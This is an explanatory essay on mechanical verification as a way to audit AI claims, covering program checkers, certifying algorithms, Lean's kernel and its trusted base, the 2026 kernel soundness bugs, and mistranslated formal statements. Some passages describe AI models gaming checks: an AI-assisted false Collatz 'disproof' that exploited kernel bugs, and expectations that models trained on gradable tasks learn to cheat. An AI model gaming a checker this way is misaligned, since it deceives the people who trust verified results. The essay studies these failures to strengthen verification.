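# Mechanical Verification as the Last Step in Auditing AI Claims

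## The argument that an audit can stop at a mechanical check

Mechanical verification uses a program to accept or reject something by fixed rules, without judgement. Examples include test runners, exact text searches, database queries that recompute a figure, and proof assistants, which check mathematical proofs step by step. Mathematicians and engineers first used these programs on human work. They are now of interest for artificial intelligence because AI systems make more claims than people can read. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) gives the example of October 2026, when OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts in one repository. About 42% of the main results had a formal version in the proof assistant Lean. Auditing such output means finding out, independently of the system that produced it, whether its claims are true.

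### The regress of auditors

Suppose one model makes a claim and a second model, or a person, audits the evidence for it. The audit is only as reliable as the auditor, so someone has to assess the auditor. Whoever does that is also an auditor and has to be assessed too.

Limiting the length of the chain does not solve the problem. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of AI evaluation, finds that even when the chain must end after finitely many steps, each step still needs an evaluator whose own adequacy nobody has certified. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), which credits Roman Yampolskiy with describing the "verifier regress" in 2017, goes further, claiming to prove that adding more AI supervisors can never remove the need for an uncertified one. That theorem concerns whether a self-modifying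 system keeps a given property, which is a much harder question than whether one claim is true. Only the informal point, that nobody has certified the last supervisor in a finite chain, applies to auditing single claims.

Testing the auditor against another auditor does not obviously help. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) reports such an attempt, which aimed to find which requirements of the EU AI Act a program could decide. Panels of language models could not find their own blind spots, so the researchers built a check for each requirement and admitted the requirement only if the check agreed with a reference judge on every trial case. The procedure admitted 43 of 173 requirements, of which 79.1% were decidable. But for 16 of the 43, the judge gave the same verdict every time. Of the other 27, only 66.7% were decidable, hardly above the 62.2% before any selection, so agreement with the judge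 was almost no evidence that a requirement was decidable.

### Why a rule-following checker looks like a way out

A program that applies fixed rules needs no insight into the subject, and its result does not depend on where the material it checks came from. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) describes a theorem-proving AI agent as a loop between a "statistical proposer", which produces a candidate proof, and a "deductive verifier", which determines whether the candidate is a proof. The verifier only has to check the candidate it is given, not decide whether an arbitrary sentence has a proof, which no program can do. According to Eigner and colleagues, the advantage is that an error in the untrusted finder can make a check fail but cannot make a false statement pass.

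Mechanical checks are useful mainly because checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. Finding two factors of 8,616,460,799 by hand takes thousands of trial divisions, but checking the answer 89,681 × 96,079 takes one multiplication. A hard Sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute or two by confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit once and that the printed digits are unchanged. However, the multiplication does not show that the two factors are prime, and a Sudoku check that omits the printed digits will accept any valid grid as the solution to any puzzle.

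Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a theory of this asymmetry in the late 1980s. Programmers could already try to prove a program correct on every input, or test it on inputs whose answers they knew. Blum and Kannan proposed a *program checker*, a second program that checks the first program's answer on a particular input. *Fast Checkers for Cryptography* (Kompella and Adleman, 1991) restates Blum's definition, which allows the checker to run the program on other inputs as well. If the program is right on all inputs, the checker must output CORRECT with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k, where the user chooses k. If the program's answer on the input being checked is wrong, the checker must output BUGGY with at least that probability. A checker could meet this definition uselessly by running a correct program for the same problem and comparing the answers, so Kompella and Adleman also require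 a checker to run much faster than any program that solves the problem.

Their own example is computing a^b mod m, which RSA encryption relies on. The checker picks a random exponent f, gets a^f and a^(b+f) from the same program, and tests whether a^b · a^f = a^(b+f) mod m. If the program is right on most exponents but wrong on b, the equation will probably fail. Most of the checker's work is confirming that the program is right on most exponents. Even so, the number of multiplications grows only with log log b, compared with log b for the fastest known way of computing the power.

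In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) require the program that produces an answer to make it easy to check. A *certifying algorithm* does this by delivering extra data, called a *certificate*, with each answer. For example, an ordinary program asked for the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 returns 6. A certifying one also returns the numbers −1 and 3, because −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must divide the left-hand side, and therefore 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6. The checker confirms the equation and that 6 divides both numbers. The user doesn't need to know how the program found −1 and 3, or why such numbers always exist.

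A bug in LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, did much to prompt this approach. In 1991 the library gained a program that decides whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. In 1993 a researcher sent LEDA's developers, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, a graph that the program had declared non-planar, together with a drawing of it without crossings. The published algorithm was correct, so the error was in the implementation. They rewrote the program to return a certificate with each answer. A "yes" comes with an embedding of the graph in the plane, and a "no" comes with a piece of the graph that cannot be drawn without crossings. The checkers for these certificates take 130 lines of code, compared with 900 for the program. For another problem in the library, finding the largest matching in a graph, the checker takes 26 lines and the program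 280.

McConnell and colleagues hold that the user needs both a short checker and a way to see why the certificate proves the answer. A complete record of a program's computation is easy to replay, but replaying it shows that the answer is right only if the program is right, which was in doubt. For many problems, nobody has yet found a good certificate. Research continues, and *Certifying Software Verification* (Beyer, 2025), presented at a seminar on certifying algorithms, covers how the idea applies to tools that verify software.

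### Claims, artefacts and the two gaps between them

Suppose a company's billing program has lost some payments, and an AI system investigates and hands in five sentences:

1. The merge algorithm, given two lists of payments in date order, always returns one list in date order that contains every payment exactly once.
2. The attached patch repairs the fault, and the patched program passes all 212 of its tests.
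3. The database manual contains the sentence "Rows with equal keys may come back in any order."
4. The fault affected 1,284 customers.
5. The update of 3 March caused the fault.

Each sentence makes a *claim*, which is what the AI system asserts, in the sense a reader will rely on. The *checker* tests an *artefact*, such as a formal statement with its proof, against a *specification*, the exact condition that someone wrote to stand for the claim. No program checks the claim directly. The checker then reports a *verdict*. A suitable check is easy to name for the first four sentences.

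| Sentence | Artefact | Checker | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Theorem | A formal statement and its proof | Proof assistant | The formal statement |
| 2. Patch | The patched program and its tests | Test runner | The results that the tests require |
| 3. Quotation | The quoted string | Exact text search | The string occurs in the manual's text |
| 4. Count | A query | Database | The query returns 1,284 |

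Sentence 5 has no row. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), an essay on AI-generated science, observes that an exact test exists only where the rules are fixed beforehand, as in games, formal mathematics or programs with tests. Nobody has fixed such rules for determining what caused a fault in this company's systems, and whether anyone could is left open here.

Eigner and colleagues describe two gaps between a claim and its verdict where an audit can go wrong. A checker closes the gap between the artefact and the verdict if it has *soundness*, meaning it never accepts an artefact that violates the specification. Soundness depends on the *trusted base*, which is everything that must work correctly for the verdict to be reliable, down to the processor. The gap between the claim and the artefact closes only if the specification has *fidelity*, meaning it has exactly the same content as the claim.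 For a theorem, this means the same objects and hypotheses, the same quantifiers ("for every", "there is") in the same order, and the same conclusion down to each number. Either gap can lead to a *false acceptance*, a verdict of "accepted" for a false claim.

A small experiment by the same researchers illustrates the difference. They had an AI agent use three mathematical tools to check the claim that the largest value of x·e^(−x) for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, about 0.36788. Lean refuted the claim when it was interpreted to mean that the maximum is exactly 0.37, and proved it when it was interpreted to mean that the maximum rounds to 0.37. Both verdicts are correct, but the relevant one depends on what the claim's author meant, and the tools cannot determine that. Asking more AI systems does not resolve this either, because systems that misread the sentence in the same way will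 agree with each other.

At least one working system uses a different component for each of the two gaps. In the workflow of *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026), built for competition problems, a reviewing agent looks for signs that the solver misunderstood the problem or gamed the check. A separate program, Comparator, confirms that the submitted theorem matches a trusted statement and that the proof is valid. The reviewing agent is also a model, so the regress remains in that part of the workflow.

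### The four premises

With these terms the argument for stopping at a mechanical check runs as follows:

1. The checker accepts only artefacts that meet the specification.
2. The specification has the same content as the claim.
3. The sources or data on which the checker runs are authentic and current.
4. The claim that went through the check is the one on which the reader relies.

Therefore, once the checker has accepted, the reader needs no further audit.

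The argument is valid, and it is appealing because it leaves people little to do. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) proposes that the verifier check the answer while the human checks the question. Fermat's Last Theorem has a short statement, but its proof is long and most people could not audit it. Once a formal proof exists, a person only has to compare the formal statement with the informal one, which Miranda considers far less work than reading the proof. He also warns that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof.

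Of the four premises, though, only soundness depends on the checker alone. Specialists can carefully examine a proof assistant or a search program once, and everyone can then rely on it for every later claim. If the regress stops anywhere, it stops at soundness. Fidelity, the state of the data and the reader's use of the result depend on the particular claim, so someone has to settle them again for each new one. Any premise can also fail while the other three hold.

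Soundness fails if, for example, the test runner crashes halfway through the 212 tests and a bug makes it report success. The verdict is then wrong even if the tests are good, the data is fresh and the reader is careful. The fault can also be in the hardware that runs the checker. McConnell and colleagues recall a version of the Pentium processor that divided incorrectly because of an incomplete table. A checker with no bugs of its own could have returned a wrong verdict on that processor if it needed division.

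The merge algorithm of sentence 1 shows how fidelity fails. Suppose the formal statement requires the output to be in date order but omits that every payment must appear in it. An algorithm that always returns an empty list satisfies this statement, and a sound proof assistant will accept the proof. *Certifying Algorithms* treats the same omission as a common pitfall in checking sorting programs. *Veritas* (2026) describes similar omissions in the official grading programs behind several tests of AI agents, found in an audit that covered about 43,000 lines of code for 82 public tasks. One grading program for an option-pricing task never compared the exercise boundary, which the task required, and another, for a physics simulation, tested no physical invariant. Such programs can accept wrong work even when they run exactly as written.

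A mechanical check can be exact but use the wrong data. The quoted sentence may appear in last year's edition of the manual but not in the current one, or the query may have run on a copy of the database made before half the complaints were filed. Binary search, a standard method for looking up a number in a sorted list, has a similar problem. To show that a number is absent, the program points to two neighbouring entries, one smaller than the number and one larger, which the checker can confirm with two comparisons. But these entries prove absence only if the list is sorted, and confirming that generally requires going through the whole list, which binary search is meant to avoid. A malicious or faulty program might also alter its input before the check, so the checker should work from a copy that the program cannot access.

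Readers can still take a passed check to show more than it does. Sentence 1 is about an algorithm, and a proof of it establishes nothing about the code that the company runs. LEDA's users made this mistake when they trusted a verdict of "non-planar" partly because the algorithm behind it was known to be correct. Similarly, a certificate shows that one answer is right, but not that the program will be right next time. The company probably commissioned the investigation to get sentence 5, and readers may trust that sentence because four accepted checks appear above it, though none of them supports it. Tools that break a text into small facts and check each one already exist, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that they leave open when enough checks have passed to accept a claim. No number of checks like these four would establish sentence 5, because the theorem,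 the tests, the quotation and the count could all be correct even if the update of 3 March had nothing to do with the lost payments.

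## What a proof assistant checks, and what must be trusted

Proof assistants have the best chance of meeting the soundness premise, because their designers make soundness depend on one small program, the *kernel*, which checks every step of a proof. Engineers already rely on kernels to check the work of AI systems. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) describe a pipeline in which AI provers write Lean proofs that production cryptographic code is correct. They conclude that AI output "cannot compromise soundness" because Lean's kernel checks every proof. Their report dates from May 2026, and in July the same kernel accepted an invalid proof.

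### From source text to a checked proof

A theorem in Lean starts as text. The article *Lean (proof assistant)* gives a very small one, which says that if "p and q" holds, then "q and p" holds:

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  apply And.intro
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line is the statement, with ∧ for "and" and → for "implies". The indented lines are *tactics*, instructions for building the proof. The first tactic assumes p ∧ q and names its proof h. The second splits the goal q ∧ p into two goals, q and p. The last two take q from the right half of h and p from the left half.

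Before the kernel can check this text, Lean must *elaborate* it by running the tactics, filling in whatever the author left implicit and producing a *proof term*, an expression in Lean's core language. Here the term amounts to `fun ⟨hp, hq⟩ => ⟨hq, hp⟩`, a function that takes a pair and returns it in reverse order. A function can be a proof because Lean treats a proposition as a type and its proofs as the members of that type. A member of p ∧ q is a pair containing a proof of p and a proof of q. A member of A → B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

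The kernel then computes the term's type and compares it with the statement. Since h has type p ∧ q, its right half has type q and its left half has type p. Pairing them in that order gives a term of type q ∧ p. The whole function therefore has type p ∧ q → q ∧ p, which is what the theorem states, and the kernel accepts the proof. Swapping the last two lines would put a proof of p where a proof of q is required, and the check would fail.

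The kernel has two harder jobs in longer proofs. It must compute expressions such as 2 + 2 and 4 to check whether they are equal, which can require unfolding thousands of definitions. It must also check new data types. Most are *inductive types*, whose definitions list every way to build a member. For instance, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. Some inductive definitions would introduce a contradiction, so the kernel tests each one against a set of rules. The rules become intricate when one type occurs inside another, as in a tree whose branches form a list of trees.

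Lean has a proposition called False, which should have no proof and which implies every other proposition. If the kernel accepts even one proof of False, any theorem can be proved. People usually demonstrate that a kernel is unsound by getting it to accept such a proof.

The kernel's verdict also depends on *axioms*, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard ones. An author can add more, including the theorem to be proved, and the kernel will accept the result because citing an axiom is a legal step. The kernel also accepts `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean has a command that prints every axiom a theorem depends on, and a reader has to check that list before relying on the verdict. The proof of `and_swap` above uses no axioms.

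Finally, an exporter can write the definitions, statements and proof terms to a plain data file that contains nothing executable. An independent checker, a kernel written by other programmers, then reads the file and repeats the check. The main one for Lean is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, users can configure its policy on axioms.

### The trusted base

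This design follows the *de Bruijn criterion*, named after N. G. de Bruijn, who built the proof-checking system Automath in the late 1960s. A proof assistant meets the criterion if a small, simple program can check the proofs it produces. It then doesn't matter how the proof was found. Lean can also prove `and_swap` with the single word `grind`, which starts an automatic search, and a language model could have written the tactics. In each case the kernel checks the resulting term in the same way, so the theorem is not at risk even if the search code or the model is full of errors.

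What remains is still more than the kernel:

| Component | What a fault in it could do | When a reader has to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's logic and the listed axioms | Make a contradiction provable by legal steps | Always |
| Kernel | Accept a term that breaks the rules | Always |
| Compiler that built the kernel | Produce a kernel that differs from its source code | Always |
| Operating system, processor, memory | Corrupt the check or its result | Always |
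| Parser and elaborator | Turn the statement into something other than what the text appears to say | For the statement, always; for the proof, only without an export |
| Exporter | Write a file that differs from what Lean holds | When an independent checker reads the export |
| Lean's own compiler and runtime | Return a wrong computed result | When the proof uses compiled evaluation, or when the checker is itself a Lean program |

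The last row concerns claims that come down to a long computation, such as confirming that no number below ten million has a certain property. The kernel can do the computation itself, but slowly, so Lean also lets an author compile it to machine code, run it, and accept the result. The kernel doesn't repeat the computation, so a compiler error could make a false theorem pass. In versions up to 4.28.0, this dependence appears in the list of axioms as `Lean.trustCompiler`. If that axiom is listed, the small-checker argument doesn't cover the whole proof.

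Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which compiled Lean programs run, has had at least one serious fault. *log who watches the watchers* describes a test of lean-zip, a compression program with a Lean proof that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte returns the original. A Claude agent ran the program more than 105 million times with tools that search for inputs that break it. It found no error in the proved code, but it found a heap overflow, a memory error that attackers can often exploit, in the C++ runtime. It also found a denial-of-service fault that no theorem had ruled out. Neither fault affects the kernel, which is separate C++ code, so no proof became invalid. But anyone who runs a verified program, or a proof checker written in Lean, also trusts the runtime.

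Kernels also differ in size. The kernel of HOL Light, an older proof assistant with a simpler logic, is about 500 lines in one file. Lean's kernel takes up a whole directory, partly because it handles inductive types and recursive computation, which HOL Light handles in code outside the kernel. Including them in the kernel makes Lean convenient but gives auditors more code to read.

### Proofs from an author nobody trusts

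Lean's editor shows blue double check marks beside a theorem once it has a proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* considers these marks enough for everyday work by an *honest* author, who may make mistakes but wants a valid proof. It treats a proof differently if it is *malicious*, meaning that its code is designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and it puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in this second group. This is a precaution and assumes nothing about what the AI system intends. A system can arrive at a trick just by trying thousands of variants until one passes.

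The distinction matters because a Lean source file can extend the language itself. It can contain *metaprograms*, which run while Lean is elaborating the file and can change what the notation means, read and write files on the computer, or interfere with the process in which the kernel runs. A reader therefore cannot rely on the check marks, or even on the printed list of axioms, because the untrusted file may have influenced what the screen shows.

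The guidance sets out a series of checks, each stronger than the one before. The check marks and the list of axioms come first, followed by lean4checker, a tool that rechecks the finished proofs. For anything that might be malicious, the guidance recommends Comparator, which the Olympiad workflow in the previous section uses. The user supplies a trusted file containing the statement. Comparator builds the untrusted solution in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine, and exports the result. It then uses only the exported data to check that the theorem matches the trusted statement, that the proof uses no forbidden axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. The untrusted author's code never runs in the process that gives the verdict. The guidance leaves it to people to judge whether the trusted statement says what its author meant.

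Klaus and colleagues' claim therefore holds only if the kernel has no exploitable bugs and the proof reaches the kernel by a route that the AI system cannot tamper with. Comparator addresses only the second condition.

### The soundness bugs of 2026

AI systems have made it much easier to look for errors in kernels. One researcher used Claude Opus 4.6 to search for proofs of False and found seven in Rocq, another widely used proof assistant, and none in Lean's official kernel. Finding nothing in one search is weak evidence of soundness, and other people found bugs in Lean's kernel in July 2026.

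Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and Lean's developers fixed it in a release of 22 July. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, the bug could make the kernel accept a proof of False, but only if a malicious metaprogram ran in the same process. Such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator keeps such programs out of that process, so its users were safe from the bug.

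The next bug was worse. On 25 July Ramana Kumar, a specialist in verified software, published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. Kumar's "disproof" contained no placeholder, and both Lean and nanoda accepted it.

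Lean's developers explained the bug in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length on the forum Tildes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's repository to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers pushed a fix one hour later. The kernel had omitted a type check on part of certain nested inductive types, a class that includes trees made of lists of trees, so it could accept an invalid expression. Ordinary source text could not trigger the bug because the elaborator catches the invalid expression. An author had to use a metaprogram to pass the definition directly to the kernel. The postmortem classes the bug as an implementation error, not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory.

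Nanoda did make the check that Lean's kernel had omitted, but it had an unrelated bug that left a name unverified in a different kind of expression. The disproof exploited both bugs at once. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported, so the disproof passed a week-old copy of nanoda. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggests that the timing reflects models becoming strong enough to find the bug.

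This time the bug works even through Comparator, according to *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, the Lean Language Reference's note for the release that fixed it. The note urges anyone who has to guard against malicious proofs to update nanoda too. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, also promised to invest in more testing and more independent kernels.

More repairs followed within two weeks. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists twelve changes to the kernel and its surroundings. Five of them repair definite soundness faults, including Hulin's bug and the Collatz bug. Two of these five faults could let Comparator accept a false theorem if the user ran no external checker alongside it. The other seven changes mostly add checks as a precaution, and one of them covers the same kind of name that nanoda had failed to verify. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc2 (2026-08-21)*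 describes a trial version that tightens the rules for inductive types again.

Five faults in one summer seems like a lot for a program on which everything else depends, though some of this probably reflects more searching. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the Collatz affair, acknowledges that Isabelle, another leading proof assistant, has had soundness bugs too. Both of Lean's July bugs needed deliberately unusual code, so a mathematician who makes an honest mistake is very unlikely to trigger one. The bugs therefore give little reason to doubt proofs that people wrote in good faith, but more reason to doubt unreviewed AI proofs, which are the concern here.

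When a kernel turns out to have a bug, its developers correct it once and anyone can run the old proofs through the new version, whereas someone has to reread everything that a careless expert approved. Lean's official kernel needs about 34 minutes of processor time to check all of Mathlib, the main Lean library of mathematics. Lean's acceptance of a proof is best treated as a result from a particular version, to be checked again whenever a fix comes out.

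### More kernels, and kernels with proofs

One response to a faulty checker is to use several. If two checkers each independently accepted one bad file in a thousand, a bad file would pass both about one time in a million. This calculation works for accidental errors, but not for an author who looks for a file that passes both, as the Collatz disproof did. Such an author still needs a separate bug in each checker, and must exploit them all in one file before any is fixed. The postmortem also concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, provided that the user keeps both checkers up to date.

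How much another checker adds depends on where its code came from. Mario Carneiro's Lean4Lean is a kernel written in Lean, but its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's, and it inherited the Collatz bug. Running it alongside the official kernel would not have exposed the bug.

The number of available kernels has grown quickly. The Lean Kernel Arena is a public site that runs checkers on a shared set of valid and invalid proofs. Breitner (2026), in *Kernel Arena Update*, counted five checkers there in February, three of them complete. By late November, the site listed 36 entries in languages including Rust, Haskell, COBOL and assembly, though some were variants of one program. The tests consisted of 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel and nanoda accepted none of the invalid proofs, but nine of the 36 entries accepted at least one, so having another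 kernel does not by itself provide assurance. A good score is also limited evidence, since the tests cover only faults someone has already thought of.

Requiring many kernels to agree can also exclude valid proofs. Lean4Lean accepted none of the invalid proofs but rejected seven of the valid ones.

A more ambitious response is to prove that the checker is correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports such a proof for parts of the kernel, and the work exposed one soundness bug. But nested inductive types are among the last areas left to formalise, so the proofs did not yet cover the part of the kernel where the Collatz bug was. Candle, a version of HOL Light that Kumar helped to write, goes further for a simpler system. Its soundness proof extends down to the machine code, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. Two checkers for Lean, con-leche (written in Lean) and con-ron (written in Rust), now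 have correctness proofs. In the Arena, neither made a wrong decision, though each declined to judge three of the invalid proofs and six of the valid ones. Both checked Mathlib faster than the official kernel did.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) applies the idea to solvers, programs that search for a solution to a set of constraints and may answer that none exists. AI agents wrote the checkers and the proofs that the checkers are correct, and a human reviewed only the specifications. The project found soundness defects in three existing proof checkers, including drat-trim, which checks proofs about logical formulas. It also found a gap in its own verification. One checker still passed verification after its exit commands were swapped, even though it then printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. The theorem covered the checker's decision but not the step that reported it.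 Philipp extended the proof to cover the choice of exit command, but the code that prints the result must still be trusted.

Philipp attaches a list of such remaining assumptions to every result. Across the project, they include Isabelle's kernel, the program that turns Isabelle definitions into code, two compilers, the parsers that read the input, and the human review of the specifications. The analysis does not cover attacks on the hardware, the operating system or the build machine. Any verified checker would have a similar list. Candle's proof, for example, was written in HOL4, another proof assistant, so it relies on HOL4's kernel.

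Users must also trust the logic itself, an assumption that no checker can remove. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Carneiro showed in 2019 that Lean's logic is consistent if a certain extension of standard set theory is. Anyone who accepts Lean's theorems has to accept some assumption of this kind, though few mathematicians would worry about it.

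Each checker's correctness proof needs another checker, but in practice this is less of a problem than the regress of auditors it may resemble. The proof usually comes from people who want it to be valid, and because it is a single proof, others can study it for years and run it through every available kernel. A kernel whose bugs can only be triggered by a deliberate trick can be relied on for an honest proof like this, and the new checker can then check proofs that may be dishonest. The argument is weaker where AI agents also write the correctness proof, as they did for Philipp.

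### A bet on the next false proof

After the Collatz affair, two people who work on these systems publicly bet $256 on whether a false proof would fool experts within a year. Max, who has a background in formal methods and cybersecurity, bet that one would. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative, took the other side. The proof must come from an AI system, pass Comparator and draw discussion, for example by claiming a significant result. At least two experienced Lean programmers must spend time on it, and the flaw must stay hidden for at least 48 hours. The flaw can be a subtly wrong statement or an exploited bug, so the bet covers more than the kernel. Kumar's disproof would have been a poor candidate because, by Max's account, anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could tell it was a cheat.

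Max argues that AI companies want to train models on tasks that a program can grade, that theorem proving is the best such task available, and that models trained this way keep learning to cheat. He also draws on his experience in security, where attacks have exploited even the physics of memory chips, and doubts that reviewers will catch every well-hidden trick.

Thomas agrees that more soundness bugs will turn up and that some model will exploit one, but he expects investigators to be able to detect the exploit. A trick that gets past the kernel tends to fail when someone examines it in another way. For example, the malformed definition in the Collatz proof produces an error when someone writes it back out as ordinary Lean source. The code needed for such tricks is also conspicuous, and the exported file is inert, so investigators can safely examine it with any tool. He worries most that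 a small exploit could go unnoticed in millions of lines of generated proof.

The two hardly disagree about whether to stop at the kernel's verdict. Thomas's confidence depends on experts continuing to look after the checkers have accepted the proof, which is a further audit. They would keep looking because a disproof of the Collatz conjecture is remarkable enough to make people suspicious before they open the file. A false lemma deep inside a library, or a false theorem about a company's billing code, would not attract that attention, so the kernel's check would probably be the last one it got.

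## Whether the formal statement is the theorem that was claimed

Even a bug-free kernel can't establish the argument's second premise, that the formal statement has the same content as the theorem it stands for. The two often differ, usually in a detail too small for the person writing the formal statement to notice. This happens even though mathematicians already write precisely, which should make a faithful statement easier to produce in mathematics than almost anywhere else.

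### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that if n is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such claims, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a formal version that looks right:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. Many mathematicians start the natural numbers at 1, but Lean's ℕ starts at 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, the inequality becomes 0 + 0 ≠ 0, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it because it is well-formed. Adding the condition that a, b and c are greater than 0 fixes the statement.

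Formalizing the theorem as a false statement is fairly harmless. A sound kernel will never accept a proof of it, so at worst somebody wastes time looking for one. A true statement that is weaker than the theorem is much worse, because it can be proved and Lean will accept the proof.

### How statements go wrong

A missing condition can have either effect, depending on where it is missing. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives a problem about a sequence of numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, …. For every positive n, the terms whose positions divide n add up to 2ⁿ, and the task is to prove that n divides aₙ. The formal version leaves out the word "positive", as the false Fermat statement does. In Lean's library, 0 has an empty set of divisors, so for n = 0 the terms add up to 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The hypothesis therefore implies that 0 = 1, so no sequence satisfies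 it and the theorem is *vacuous*, meaning that it holds only because it applies to nothing. Anyone can prove it in a line or two without thinking about divisibility. Another of the paper's examples concerns an infinite repeating word with smallest period N. The formal hypothesis requires that no number below N is a period, but no word satisfies this, because 0 is below N and shifting a word by zero places always leaves it unchanged.

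Default values cause another group of errors. Mathematicians leave 2/0 undefined, but a function in Lean has to return something for every input of its type. Lean's library therefore sets 2/0 and the real square root of −1 to 0, and in ℕ it sets 2 − 3 to 0. One problem in the same audit compares the set M of all numbers a² + 1 with the set N of all numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. M lies inside N, because substituting b = a + 2 into b² − 4b + 5 gives a² + 1. The formal version does the subtraction in ℕ, so b = 1, 2 and 3 all give 5 instead of 2, 1 and 2. N then no longer contains 2, which is in M, and N lies inside M instead.

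A default value can also stand in for an object that doesn't exist. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, imagine a textbook that considers the equation x₁ + x₂ = n and takes the least n for which it has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such n, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution. If the textbook then defined r as 1/(n + 1) and stated that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, the statement would be about a number that doesn't exist. But Lean's library returns 0 as the least element of an empty set of natural numbers, so r is 1 in the formal version and Lean accepts the proof.

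A changed constant is easy to overlook when skimming. Changing n ≥ 3 to n ≥ 2 in the Fermat statement makes it false, since 3² + 4² = 5². With n ≥ 4, the statement (with the positivity condition restored) is true but doesn't cover cubes, and a reader could mistake a proof of it for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

The mistake can also be in a definition that the statement uses. One competition problem asks for a proof that if the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in a plane is coloured red, there are at least 1,991 red points. The formal theorem has the correct conclusion, but the first version of its definition of "red points" also paired each point with itself, so all 997 original points counted as red. This version also omitted the condition that the points are different, which made the theorem false, since 997 copies of one point have only one midpoint. Adding only that condition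 would have made the theorem true but easier to prove than the problem.

Sometimes the formal statement is correct but covers only part of the claim. Buzzard notes on Xena that in about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader who sees only that the paper comes with checked code could easily assume it does.

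### How much someone has to read

To know what a formal statement means, a reader has to read the definitions it uses, the definitions those use, and so on. The reader can leave the lemmas and proofs to the kernel. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but the theorem can be stated in one or two, using only whole numbers, powers and inequalities from Mathlib. Human experts check Mathlib carefully, so a reader can usually trust its definitions.

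Other theorems take far more code to state formally. The Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems, is about which geometric shapes polynomial equations can describe. According to Xena, a formal version proposed for Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because Mathlib doesn't yet define some of the objects the conjecture mentions.

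The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which fall into several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof. The file containing the formal statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of them contain the definitions that matter. These have to define all the sporadic groups, most of which are not in Mathlib. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully.

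A specialist could read 5,600 lines once, and other theorems about the same groups could then use the definitions without a second reading. Someone would still have to check how each new statement uses them, but that may mean reading only a few lines. Apparently nobody has done the first reading here.

### Whether a proof is evidence for the statement

Buzzard thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the classification is correctly stated is that Axiom's code proves it. This reasoning is good, though limited. According to the theorem, every finite simple group is on the list. If the definition of one sporadic group mistakenly described some other group, the real group would be missing from the list. The statement would then be false, and a sound kernel would not accept a proof of it. A proof therefore rules out many errors that a reader could easily miss in thousands of lines of definitions.

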